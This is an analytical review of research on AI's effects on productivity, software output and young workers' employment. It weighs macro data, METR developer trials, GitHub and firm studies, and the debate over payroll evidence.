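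However, Federal Reserve staff conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that the productivity pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's own effect has been small so far. According to a Kansas City Fed analysis described by Fortune (2026), a few industries account for most of the recent gains, even though AI adoption has spread much more widely.

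The most recent data are weaker still. Total factor productivity is the output left over after accounting for the amount of labour and capital used. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that it grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. Over the same year, the time that workers said AI saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. At the ratio used above, this should have added about 0.4% to productivity. The figures show no sign of that gain, but one year of this statistic is too noisy to rule it out, because something else could have lowered productivity by a similar amount. When executives mention AI and productivity together on calls with investors, about 95% of the sentences concern future gains.

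AI has affected GDP much more visibly through construction than through productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it, so a boom in data centres is weak evidence of whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates the effect of this spending with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy and deliberately leaves productivity out.

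By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. A $30,000 imported chip adds $30,000 to investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so buying it leaves GDP unchanged. After imports, about 0.3% of GDP remains, which is also the total effect in the model. The boom in AI companies' shares has made their owners richer and more willing to spend. Including this effect on spending doubles the total to 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

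Both figures could reverse. In the same model, if the building boom ended and the AI stock gains were lost, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. A productivity gain would last longer, since workers who have learned a faster method can keep using it after the construction ends. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### The materials laboratory

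A paper that appeared in November 2024 stood out because results elsewhere were so modest. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described a large American company giving its more than 1,000 researchers an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. It also said the company rolled out the tool in random order, which would have made the study one of the strongest in the field.

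Many careful people believed the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists citations by The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service, along with praise from two leading MIT economists. One of them, Acemoglu, praised it even though his own forecast for AI is among the lowest. In a draft dated 6 May 2025, Dillon and colleagues listed it among the few studies of AI in real workplaces.

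Ten days later, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that a confidential review had led it to seek the paper's withdrawal from public discussion. MIT said it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research" but did not publish its detailed findings. The website that hosted the paper removed it. According to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), the site cited doubts about the data and incomplete approval from the board that reviews research on human subjects.

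Some warning signs were visible from the start. Ha (2025) notes in *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits* that the student's paper did not identify the laboratory. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also withheld the name of the company they studied, so anonymity alone proves little. But few companies employ over 1,000 materials researchers, and a reader could reasonably have asked which of them had run a huge randomised experiment and given the records to a single student. Colleagues could also have checked the ethics approval.

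The results were also surprisingly large for this kind of work. Discovering a material, patenting it and building a product around it involve many people and slow physical tests, and gains elsewhere shrink under those conditions. Yet the paper reported a larger effect on discoveries than Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found on short, repetitive chats. Because the result depended on data that nobody else had examined, it should no longer count as evidence for or against the idea that AI speeds up research.

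### The pilots that "failed"

The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Aditya Challapally and three colleagues at MIT's NANDA project, which develops technology for networks of AI agents. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

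The 95% failure rate covers all organisations, including the 80% that never piloted an AI tool built for a specific business task. The researchers estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded by this standard, which would make the failure rate among them 75%. The report's summary added to the confusion between the two rates by also describing the 5% as a share of pilots. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the researchers estimated that 50% of organisations had reached a pilot and 40% had gone on to use them.

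Even the 5% figure is uncertain, since it would amount to only two or three of the 52 organisations. Three successes out of 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16% if the sample were random, which it was not. The researchers judged success from interviews, not company accounts, and described their figures as only "directionally accurate". They also recommended AI systems that learn and act on their own, a field in which their project has an interest.

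A pilot with no measurable effect on profit has not necessarily failed. The Microsoft trial measured no effect on profit, but it still cut the time people spent on email. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which covers thousands of firms and has a published method, is better evidence of how rarely companies see results from AI. Its similar-sounding figure of 89% is the share of executives who saw no change in sales per employee, including some whose firms did not use AI at all.

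## AI coding tools and software output

Software developers took up generative AI early, and their work is unusually well recorded. Most keep their code on sites such as GitHub, which log every change. A commit is a saved batch of changes. A pull request is a proposal, usually made of several commits, that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared program. A release is a numbered version for people to install. Researchers can count all three, so they can track a gain in speed from writing code through to releasing software.

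### The trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. The 16 experienced developers in the trial worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When the developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

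Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, with economists forecasting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The measured times were the developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task, so they had recorded a slowdown without noticing it. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer could only guess how much time AI had saved or added. Workers make the same kind of guess when they report in surveys how many hours AI saves them.

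Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, so writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look more productive. But the setting made it hard for AI to help. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers already knew them well, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models. The study tested tools from early 2025, so its finding is now historical.

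### Why the repeat gave no reliable answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and explains why they are unreliable.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
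|---|---|---|
| Original 16, February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the originals, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the figure as new proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both later intervals include zero, and they account only for chance, not for the problems that made METR doubt its data.

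The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to join a trial that would take it away for half their tasks. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from joining.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Leaving out such tasks can make the measured time saving too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI would cut eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. The total saving would be 26%, but if the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving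 is 10%.

It had also become difficult to measure how long each task took, because developers often worked on another task while an AI agent ran, and some ran several agents at once. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that its figures probably understate the benefit of AI, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. It called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

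### What METR tried next

A survey doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it again relies on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value because people who can build a data dashboard in an hour will also build some that would not have been worth a day's work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

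A researcher at METR (2026) took a different approach, using a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven colleagues would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound because they cover only tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code.

In the newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI and were randomly assigned a model. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold back tasks from the study. But the experiment compares two models on a single task with an unusually clear goal,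 so it cannot measure AI's total effect on a developer's working week.

### Less of the gain at every stage

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) lacks random assignment but covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It dates each developer's first use of an AI tool from public traces and internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, from early 2025, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Unattended agents, which spread from May 2025, carry out an assigned task and submit a finished pull request.

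Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who did not use the tool and had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the researchers required each comparison developer to have made a pull request on the matching date.

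Their event study shows no sign of a pre-trend. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, autocomplete had raised commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the gain to 140%, and adding unattended agents brought it to 180%, or 2.8 times the original number. The gains shrank as the researchers moved from code towards finished software:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | All three, compared with before |
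|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

To check whether busy people would have produced more anyway, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, had a burst of activity that soon faded. Users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, settled at 23% more commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so 23% is a rough upper limit on how much of the AI effect comes from people adopting tools when they are already busy. It is far below the 109% for supervised agents.

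The 180% figure is an average of individual developers' percentage gains, so it can overstate the growth in total commits. If one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another from 50 to 55, their average gain is 55%, but their combined total rises only 13%. This matters here because the least active developers gained most. With supervised agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more.

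The figure for releases is the least reliable. It excludes most of the sample, because the method only works for developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption. It also varies widely by tool, with Claude Code's users making 29% more releases while users of OpenAI's Codex and of GitHub's supervised agent showed practically no change. Claude Code may be better at helping people finish software, or it may have attracted more skilled developers, and the study's design makes it impossible to tell which.

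### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model, in which the slowest stage of a process limits the whole. At each stage, developers combine the previous stage's output with their own effort. Someone has to check that the code works, fit it into the program and decide whether it is ready for customers. If AI produces much more code but people have no more time for these tasks, much of the extra code goes to waste.

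How much extra code goes to waste when reviewing is scarce depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, and extra buses are useless without extra drivers. Above one, plenty of code could largely make up for scarce reviewing. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

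In the model, if one stage's output rises to *A* times its old level, the next stage's output rises to

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output, which they estimate at 0.75. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. Suppose AI doubles the lines of code, so that *A* is 2. Then 2^−3 is 0.125, three-quarters of that is 0.094, and adding 0.25 gives 0.344. Raising 0.344 to the power −1/3 gives 1.43, so the next stage produces 43% more. With an elasticity of one, it would have produced 68% more. Feeding each result into the formula again gives the later stages:

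| Stage | If lines of code double | If lines of code grow without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +43% | +59% |
| Commits | +25% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +17% | +20% |
| Projects | +11% | +14% |
| Releases | +8% | +9% |

In this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9% if AI did nothing else. Directly doubling pull requests, which come later in the process, would raise releases by 25% because only two more stages follow. This may be why agents, which can test code and prepare pull requests, increased releases more than autocomplete did.

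For autocomplete, which raised lines of code by 228%, the model predicts 9% more releases, and the measured gain was 10%. This close match is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose both θ and σ to fit the autocomplete results. They describe the model as highly stylised. It assumes that developers never spend the time they save on writing on reviewing instead, though many surely do. AI also tends to write longer code than people, so part of the steep drop after the first row may reflect the extra length rather than a shortage of human attention. The elasticity is best read as a summary of how quickly the gains shrank, and it should rise if AI can do more of the checking.

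### More apps, but no more use of them

Data from several app stores suggest that developers are releasing more software. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's App Store gained about 100,000 new apps in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before coding agents arrived. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

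Total use of new apps stayed flat or fell, as measured by the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no more time to discover apps than before.

The evidence does not quite support Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the new apps did not help people find software that suits them better. They base it on the larger share of apps that fail to find an audience, but the number that find one could still have risen. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Three months is also a short time for a new app to find an audience.

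App stores don't carry most of the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, and the GitHub data cover only public projects. Company records provide some of the missing data.

### Inside companies, reviewers become the bottleneck

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from about 700 firms that track their engineers' work through an analytics platform. Firms adopted AI at different times, so the study compares those that had adopted it with those that had not yet. After firms introduced agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and made 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks that the firms completed and put into use barely rose, and the data rule out a gain above 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

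These coding gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton measured the effects of adoption at the level of the firm, which includes engineers who hardly used AI. They found no significant change in employment, though their estimate for engineers alone is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Payroll records show in more detail what has happened to the youngest developers.

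*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools, so it is closer to a best case than a typical one.

The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues estimated AI's contribution using difference-in-differences, with developers whose AI use had not changed as the comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI raised pull requests 1.46-fold by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could reflect better AI models, automated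 reviewing or something unrelated to AI.

Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. Estimates of the effect that treated adoption as a single step ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target for pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

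As in the model, the strain appeared at the next stage. Pull requests across the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The firm coped by handing much of the work to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

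The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code will be to maintain. These problems could take years to appear. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

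### Who gains most

At this firm, adoption helped junior and senior engineers by similar amounts. Managers gained most, with 86% more pull requests, probably because AI let people who had been writing little code take it up again. The age of the code made a bigger difference than rank. Developers produced 44% more in projects started since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. That fits METR's first trial, in which experts worked on large, mature projects.

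Daniotti and co-authors found in a 2026 *Science* paper, cited by He and colleagues, that the gains went mostly to experienced developers, while Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active. Both findings can be true, because some experienced developers code only occasionally. Neither study shows whether beginners who rely on AI still learn to program, which researchers have tested in a separate trial.

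The studies also disagree about whether developers gain more because they get better at using AI or because the models improve. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect among Claude Code's earliest users jumped after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which they attribute to the model. A study of one firm by He and colleagues found that output rose with each person's accumulated use, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after that release. But few of the firm's developers were still working without AI when Opus 4.5 came out, and only 36 were after Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, so the comparison is imprecise.

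### How much code AI writes

Estimates of AI's share of code vary widely depending on what researchers count. By early 2026, more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub carried Claude Code's signature. That figure is a minimum for AI's share, because it covers only one tool and misses AI-written code that developers submit under their own names. At the firm that set the doubling target, about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI by April 2026, though the label doesn't show how much a person planned, corrected or rewrote.

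The most extreme figures come from Anthropic, which makes AI coding tools. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that research output per person more than doubled, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption is a big one because AI-written code can be wordy.

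METR has also tried to measure what Anthropic gains from this code. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning.

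## Young workers in US payroll records

Firms that get more work out of each employee don't necessarily employ fewer people. The best-known evidence that some firms now employ fewer young people comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records first released in August 2025. In the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. They call this a description of what happened, not an estimate of AI's effect. There is disagreement about how much of the gap is due to AI.

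### Where the 19% comes from

The records belong to ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a client joining or leaving ADP would not look like a burst of hiring or departures. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. About 30% of them had no job title on file, and the researchers filled these gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records where they could.

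They then sorted occupations into fifths using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, support workers, receptionists and software developers. The least exposed includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides.

| Employment of 22–25-year-olds | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Other three fifths | 100 | 110 |

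If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would also stand at 110. They stand at 89, which is 19% lower. That gap combines an actual fall of 11% with the growth that did not occur.

The exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of this age group's jobs at the start. Growth in other occupations offset most of their losses, so total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Some of that growth may come from people who couldn't find exposed jobs, and the comparison counts them twice, as a loss in the exposed occupations and as a gain in the others. If they account for half of the growth, both groups of occupations would otherwise have grown by 5%, and the shortfall in exposed jobs would be 15%.

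Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6% in the whole sample, so the records contain no sign of mass displacement.

### Why the headline changed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a decline of 13% in the first version of their paper and 16% in their November 2025 update. Both figures compare occupations within the same firm, so that trouble at a particular employer could not drive the result. The 19% figure is a raw comparison without this adjustment, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. On the raw measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% about a year later.

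The within-firm estimate weakened after the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles. Under the first version's sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth was 11.7 log points in 2025 (log points are close to percentages for changes of this size). With the new data it is 5.3, which is small enough to be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8. Oddly, the largest within-firm decline is therefore no longer in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledge that the weaker estimate raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

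### Fewer hires, and automated tasks

The employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations comes from hiring, which has fallen in both groups but further in the more exposed one. Firms in the sample are not pushing young people out of exposed jobs. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their employers, and the drop is at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged, either for new recruits or for people who stayed with the same firm.

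Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the type of AI use matters by applying the Anthropic Economic Index's split between automated and collaborative conversations to occupations. Employment growth among 22–25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower where the automated share was one standard deviation higher. The difference was under 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and under 1 point for those over 50. A higher collaborative share was associated with no decline among young workers and slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

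The researchers regard this age pattern as their most direct evidence of how AI might be affecting employment, and neither interest rates nor remote work obviously explains it. But the occupations at the two ends of the scale differ in more than their use of Claude. Those with high automation shares include accountants and receptionists, while those with high collaborative shares include registered nurses and general maintenance workers. Demand for nurses can grow for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The results are similar when the researchers drop occupations with little Claude use, which removes some of this problem.

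### Half the gap disappears with education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own paper contains the hardest test for the AI explanation. For each occupation, they calculated how much employment of 22–25-year-olds changed between November 2022 and June 2026. They then compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, first directly and then adjusting for other differences between the occupations. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

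| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and the confidence interval then just includes zero. The gap may therefore reflect a weak job market for graduates in general. The pandemic disrupted their schooling, and employers may have become less willing to hire them for reasons unrelated to AI.

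Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be the channel through which AI acts. Chatbots are best at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and graduates' jobs rely heavily on it. The degree shares date from 2017, so AI cannot have altered them, but they may measure much the same thing as the exposure scores. In that case, controlling for them removes part of AI's effect. Similarly, hot weather would seem to have less effect on ice cream sales in an analysis that controlled for the number of people wearing sunglasses.

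The reply is reasonable, but it would apply equally to any other shock to educated office work. The researchers treat −18 and −9 as the ends of a range, and the payroll data cannot show where in that range the true value lies. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a degree share above 35%, so that group has no graduate jobs to use as a comparison.

Splitting the occupations by education gives mixed evidence on whether AI caused the decline in young people's employment. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, and the same pattern appears among workers up to age 30. A weak market for graduates cannot easily explain that. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young people fell about as much in the less exposed occupations as in the more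 exposed ones. If AI were the main cause, it should have fallen clearly more in the more exposed ones.

### The gap was already moving

Exposed occupations did well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. In the records that go back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. By November 2022 this relative employment was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level, and it has since fallen about another 17 points.

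Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a pandemic boom cannot explain this last stretch, because the decline should have stopped once it reached the normal level. Their argument does not rule out a slower change that began before ChatGPT and continued after it. The exposed occupations lost a little under half a point a month relative to the least exposed from mid-2020 to November 2022, and about 0.4 points a month from then until June 2026. One cause may have replaced another around the time ChatGPT appeared, but there is no sign of it in the average pace of decline.

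According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming doubts that AI caused the fall in junior hiring, because he dates its start to about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work instead. A New York Fed analysis described in the same article found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely.

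Researchers disagree about whether remote work accounts for the AI pattern. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job postings, found that allowing for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's records and found that the link with AI exposure grew stronger while the link with remote work shrank. The results seem to differ because the data differ, and neither source covers the whole labour market.

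### The case for interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) makes the fullest case for interest rates as the explanation, in reply to the version with the 16% headline figure. Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI. In a database of 238 million US job advertisements, vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March.

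They also find it implausible that AI had an effect so quickly. In the payroll data they were responding to, almost half of the decline for young software engineers and support workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let businesses build ChatGPT's model into their own software in March 2023, and it released a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months.

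*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to think that it could automate more office work, but did not change their hiring plans. This is evidence against the possibility that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that higher interest rates could hurt young workers most because a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group even if it treats all ages alike. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hired and dismissed nobody for a year, the 22–25 group would shrink by 25%, because everyone would be a year older and the group would contain three years' worth of people instead of four. Every older group would stay the same size, gaining as many people from below as it lost at the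 top. In the job advertisements, junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations did fall roughly in parallel.

This explains well why a slump in hiring shows up among 22–25-year-olds, but not why hiring slumped more in exposed occupations, since young people in other jobs get older too. Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute that difference to industry. They consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and these industries employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth, against less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

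Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that, by a published measure, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure (Fortune, 2026). When they adjust for this sensitivity, the gap is 18 points. They concede that the measure is based on interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office work in 2022. Excluding technology firms, which should remove much of that industry's post-pandemic correction, narrows the gap only from 19 points to 17 among firms on record since 2021.

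Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall. Rates may well have started the slump, but they don't explain its most recent year well.

### What unemployment claims add

Frank and colleagues looked for the same deterioration in unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and month, they compared the number of people claiming benefits from each of 22 broad occupation groups with the number employed in it. Workers in exposed groups are normally much less likely to claim than others. That gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. The risk for exposed workers rose before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards, whereas a rise caused by ChatGPT would have come after its release.

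When the researchers ignored interest rates, exposed occupations appeared to face a large and highly significant increase in risk after ChatGPT's release. That effect was no longer significant once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates. This is a reason for caution about studies that treat November 2022 as the start of an experiment. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were the true cause, because the period of high rates largely overlaps with the period after ChatGPT's release.

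Unemployment claims also miss the people at the centre of the dispute. A graduate who never got a first job usually has no claim to make, and the payroll gap comes from hiring. Frank and colleagues therefore turned to 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they calculated

100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs,

where the shares are those of new first jobs that members of that class started in a given month. If the class of 2022 took 20% of all such jobs one month but only 18% of the highly exposed ones, it scores −10. The classes of 2021 and 2022 scored below earlier classes at the same stage, and did so before ChatGPT's release. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, and neither shortfall moved sharply when ChatGPT appeared.

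Job starts in these profiles end in December 2024, so they cannot show whether AI became the main cause later. Some findings are also compatible with an AI effect. The pay premium for a first job in a more exposed occupation shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release, although the salaries are a data company's estimates. But graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that AI can perform found work slightly faster than others after the release, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had made those skills worthless.

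Frank belongs to the same Stanford lab as Brynjolfsson and to a Microsoft institute. The two teams' findings are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Both see a decline that began early and then continued, but they differ over what to call the later part.

### Weaker in national surveys, visible in government records

ADP's clients are not a miniature of the American economy. The sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and highly exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for the period from 2022 to 2024:

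| Gap between most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The national gap of 2 points is indistinguishable from zero. But in professional, information and financial services the two sources agree closely, so the decline there is not peculiar to ADP's clients. The sources disagree mostly in schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in others. Part of this comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Without the weights, the national gap is about 5 points, still far below 13. Multiplying the 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would therefore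 not give a valid national total.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, supports the payroll study with government records that link employees to employers. It sorts jobs by industry and state instead of occupation. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, hiring of 22–24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low, and their employment dropped by 12% over the next ten quarters after statistical adjustment. As in the ADP data, the main cause was fewer hires. However, a fall in hiring within months of the release fits a slowdown already under way at least as well as it fits companies reorganising their work around a new chatbot.

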